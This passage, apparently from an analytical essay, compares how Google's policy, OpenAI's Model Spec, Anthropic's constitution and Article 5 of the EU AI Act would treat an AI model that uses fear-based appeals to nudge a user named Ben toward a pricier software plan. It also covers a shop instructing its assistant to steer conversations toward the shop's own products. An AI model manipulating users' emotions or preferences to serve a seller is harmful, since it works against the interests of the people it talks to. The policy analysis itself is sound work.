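| Google's threshold | Doesn't regulate single conversations | Doesn't regulate single conversations |
| OpenAI's *Model Spec* | Forbidden | Forbidden if it serves OpenAI's revenue or the assistant's own agenda |
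| Anthropic's constitution | Forbidden if it could cause real harm or she would object | Forbidden if it exploits his emotions against his interests |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Banned only if significant harm is likely | Banned only if it also impairs his ability to make an informed decision |

Article 5 doesn't mention preferences. It could cover a change in what someone wants, but only if a manipulative technique caused the change and the other conditions hold. Ben's case might fail the test even if he had bought something much more expensive, because he knows all the relevant facts. A regulator could reply that constant appeals to fear prevent people from weighing facts properly. Either way, the harm from a software plan that costs 10 more is almost certainly too small. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, don't in themselves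 count as harmful manipulation.

OpenAI's ban on promoting its own plans is easier to apply, since we don't have to decide whether Ben lost or gained 2. It also removes a reason to influence him. But it doesn't cover other companies that build products on OpenAI's models. In one of the document's examples, a shop tells its assistant to steer conversations towards the shop's own products, and OpenAI treats this as acceptable. The seller of the premium plan could therefore build its own assistant and tell it to promote upgrades. Ben's protection would then depend on whether a truthful appeal to his fears breaks the rules against manipulation.
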